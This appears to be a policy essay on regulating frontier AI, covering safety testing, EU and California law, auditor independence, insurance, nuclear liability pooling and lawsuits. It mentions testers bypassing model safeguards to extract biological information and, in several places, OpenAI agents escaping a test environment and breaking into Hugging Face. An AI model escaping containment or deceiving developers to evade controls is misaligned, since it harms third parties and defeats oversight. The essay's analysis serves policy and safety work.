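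Regulators need good information to make safety rules work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but it relies on developers to give it access because no British law obliges them to. With that access, the institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). They took about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information from one model, but more than seven hours to find one for another model released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it doesn't establish how many criminals the extra time would deter.

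Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

Such fines largely avoid the problem that companies can't pay for the harm they cause. The Commission can punish a missing test or a misleading document before anyone is hurt, so the fine doesn't have to match the possible harm. A company that could never pay for a $100bn disaster can pay a €15m fine, and has reason to avoid one. The Commission has less power over dangers that arise before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European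 market.

Regulators also learn from incident reports. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The attack might still qualify under a provision that covers models deceiving their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's definition therefore leaves out many near misses, the kind of incident from which aviation has learned the most. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment, even if it does no damage.

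### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator with few staff can rely on outside auditors to examine developers. Illinois and California have both legislated on AI audits, and AI companies have also made promises that no court can enforce. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor at each company.

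An evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the 27 June alert the day it appeared. Whether that would have prevented the attack depends on what the evaluator could do next. An evaluator who can read and understand the alerts, but has no authority to stop a test or inform a regulator, can only try to persuade the staff on call. Under a voluntary promise, the developer can also choose the evaluator and end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

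The auditor that passed Jensen Farms' packing plant was working for the farm. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement for auditing factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of them broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

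The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Smoke is also easier to re-test than a language model, because two competent teams may disagree about what a test of a model proves. Still, who chooses the auditor seems to matter at least as much as who pays. The regulator of America's national banks funds its work by charging the banks fees, and it stations examiners inside the largest ones. The banks can't dismiss an examiner who finds something embarrassing. A similar fee on frontier developers could fund evaluators whom a public body selects.

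Regulators rarely have to pay for harm they fail to prevent. After a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed more than 120 people in 1973, claimants argued that American officials had negligently approved the aircraft. The US Supreme Court rejected their case in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), because the law protects officials' judgement about how closely to check manufacturers. The Court allowed a suit over a polio vaccine in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), because officials had allegedly skipped a step that the law required. British law also generally protects financial regulators from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith.

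Without this protection, taxpayers would pay the damages, and officials who feared lawsuits might refuse to approve anything. But the protection also leaves the regulator, like a developer that bears none of the loss, with too little financial reason to take care. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA faced a congressional inquiry and a new law but did not have to pay damages. Such an inquiry would be much easier if an AI regulator had to publish its reasons for clearing a model. Legislators could also follow *Berkovitz* and specify a few checks that officials may not skip.

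### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance always spreads a loss, but it reduces the chance of one only if the insurer can influence the firm's behaviour. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of causing a $500m loss and buys full cover at a fair price of $10m. A $2m precaution would halve the risk. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium stays the same and the developer has no reason to spend the money. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard. If the insurer can observe the precaution and lowers the premium to $5m, the developer saves $3m overall.

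In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when an insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He finds that insurance has the most room to improve safety where firms would otherwise take far too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for the harm, are racing competitors, or expect a government rescue. Insurance can therefore do more about catastrophes that harm third parties than about faulty products, because customers already punish companies whose products fail. He also thinks young industries with optimistic founders tend to ignore rare disasters.

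If the law made the developer with $1bn in assets from the earlier example buy $15bn of cover, and the insurer could observe its precautions, the developer would face $16bn of the possible loss through its premiums and its own assets. By the same formula, it would spend $80m on safety instead of $20m, and the chance of an accident would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

Insurers do not always use this influence. Trout acknowledges that they have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, accepted box-ticking as proof of safety, or encouraged clients to hide information. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose the developer to a competitor that doesn't. He expects the market to provide little useful cover for AI catastrophes on its own, and recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against them. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own one specialised mutual insurer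 that covers them. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it wholly owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

A single insurer has no competitor to undercut it, and each member of a mutual would have reason to object if another took reckless risks. But in a mutual with five members, the largest developer might pay half the premiums and be hard to discipline. The insurer would also have to price disasters that have never happened. It could start with a cautious guess and adjust it after each near miss, but only if developers reported near misses honestly. If an insurer can't assess a risk at all, compulsory insurance becomes either a ban or an arbitrary tax.

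### How American nuclear operators share losses

In the 1950s, American power companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without protection from unlimited claims, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to address both problems. It now provides compensation in two layers:

1. The operator of each large plant must buy $500m of private liability insurance.
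2. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, this layer comes to almost $16bn.

Beyond that, the act caps the industry's liability, and Congress would have to decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. Other firms, such as parts suppliers, share the operator's protection, so an injured person doesn't have to work out which firm made the mistake. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up most of the defences they could otherwise raise. Trout similarly finds that insurance works best when the law directs claims to one party, regardless of fault.

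The second layer gives each owner a financial stake in every other owner's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66bn for an accident at another company's plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose inspectors visit and grade every plant. Fear of stricter regulation and public opposition probably motivated this at least as much as the shared liability did. Insurers paid about $71m after Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required payments from the second layer.

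The main objection is that the cap is a subsidy. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100bn. An American accident that costly would exceed the fund many times over and leave the rest to victims and taxpayers. As in the example of the $1bn developer, an operator that pays for only part of the harm has too little reason to prevent it. But a federal regulator licenses each American reactor and can shut it down, so the United States doesn't depend on liability for nuclear safety.

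Frontier AI has too few developers to copy the nuclear scheme directly. Five developers would each have to contribute $3.2bn to match the nuclear fund, and a company like Character Technologies could never have paid that much. It would also be harder to work out whom to charge, because a cyberattack might come from a copied model that several firms had altered, while a reactor that has melted down is easy to identify. Developers would also have to let their competitors' inspectors see valuable secrets. This is less of a problem for nuclear operators, who mostly sell electricity in different regions and so compete less with one another.

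A shared fund could be useful for hosted models and internal tests, where it is clear whose system did the damage. A liability cap would be easier to justify if developers also had to satisfy a regulator with the authority to stop them, as nuclear operators do.

### Lawsuits while legislation stalls

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, if legislators could have only one. But they want tort law to supplement regulation. Tort law already applies to any activity that carelessly puts people at risk, so nobody has to foresee a technology and write rules for it. Courts can adapt as precautions improve, and an industry finds it harder to influence many judges than one agency. The prospect of damages also gives developers a reason to do more than the rules require, because courts usually treat compliance as the minimum.

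The strongest reply to their ranking is that American legislators have not offered the choice. Congress has passed none of the bills on AI liability, but California's attorney general could sue OpenAI under laws written long before language models existed. Existing tort law can also apply to new kinds of accidents. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that, during a company's tests, writes a computer worm that escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable for negligence. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

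Lawsuits are a slow way to make rules. More than six years passed between the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and the verdict against Tesla, and the appeal is still unresolved. In six years, a frontier developer might release a dozen models. Most claims also settle, as the first ones against Character Technologies did, so judges get few chances to explain what a careful developer should have done.

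A lawsuit can still have an effect before any verdict. The Los Angeles Times credits the families' suits against Character Technologies with prompting California's politicians to pass new chatbot safety bills, and the company introduced limits for minors. Lawsuits can therefore help to get stalled legislation moving, as well as fill the gap while there is no law. This requires surviving victims or relatives who can identify the company and are willing to describe their losses in public. For a $100bn disaster, waiting for lawsuits to prompt legislation would be a poor substitute for making a rule beforehand.
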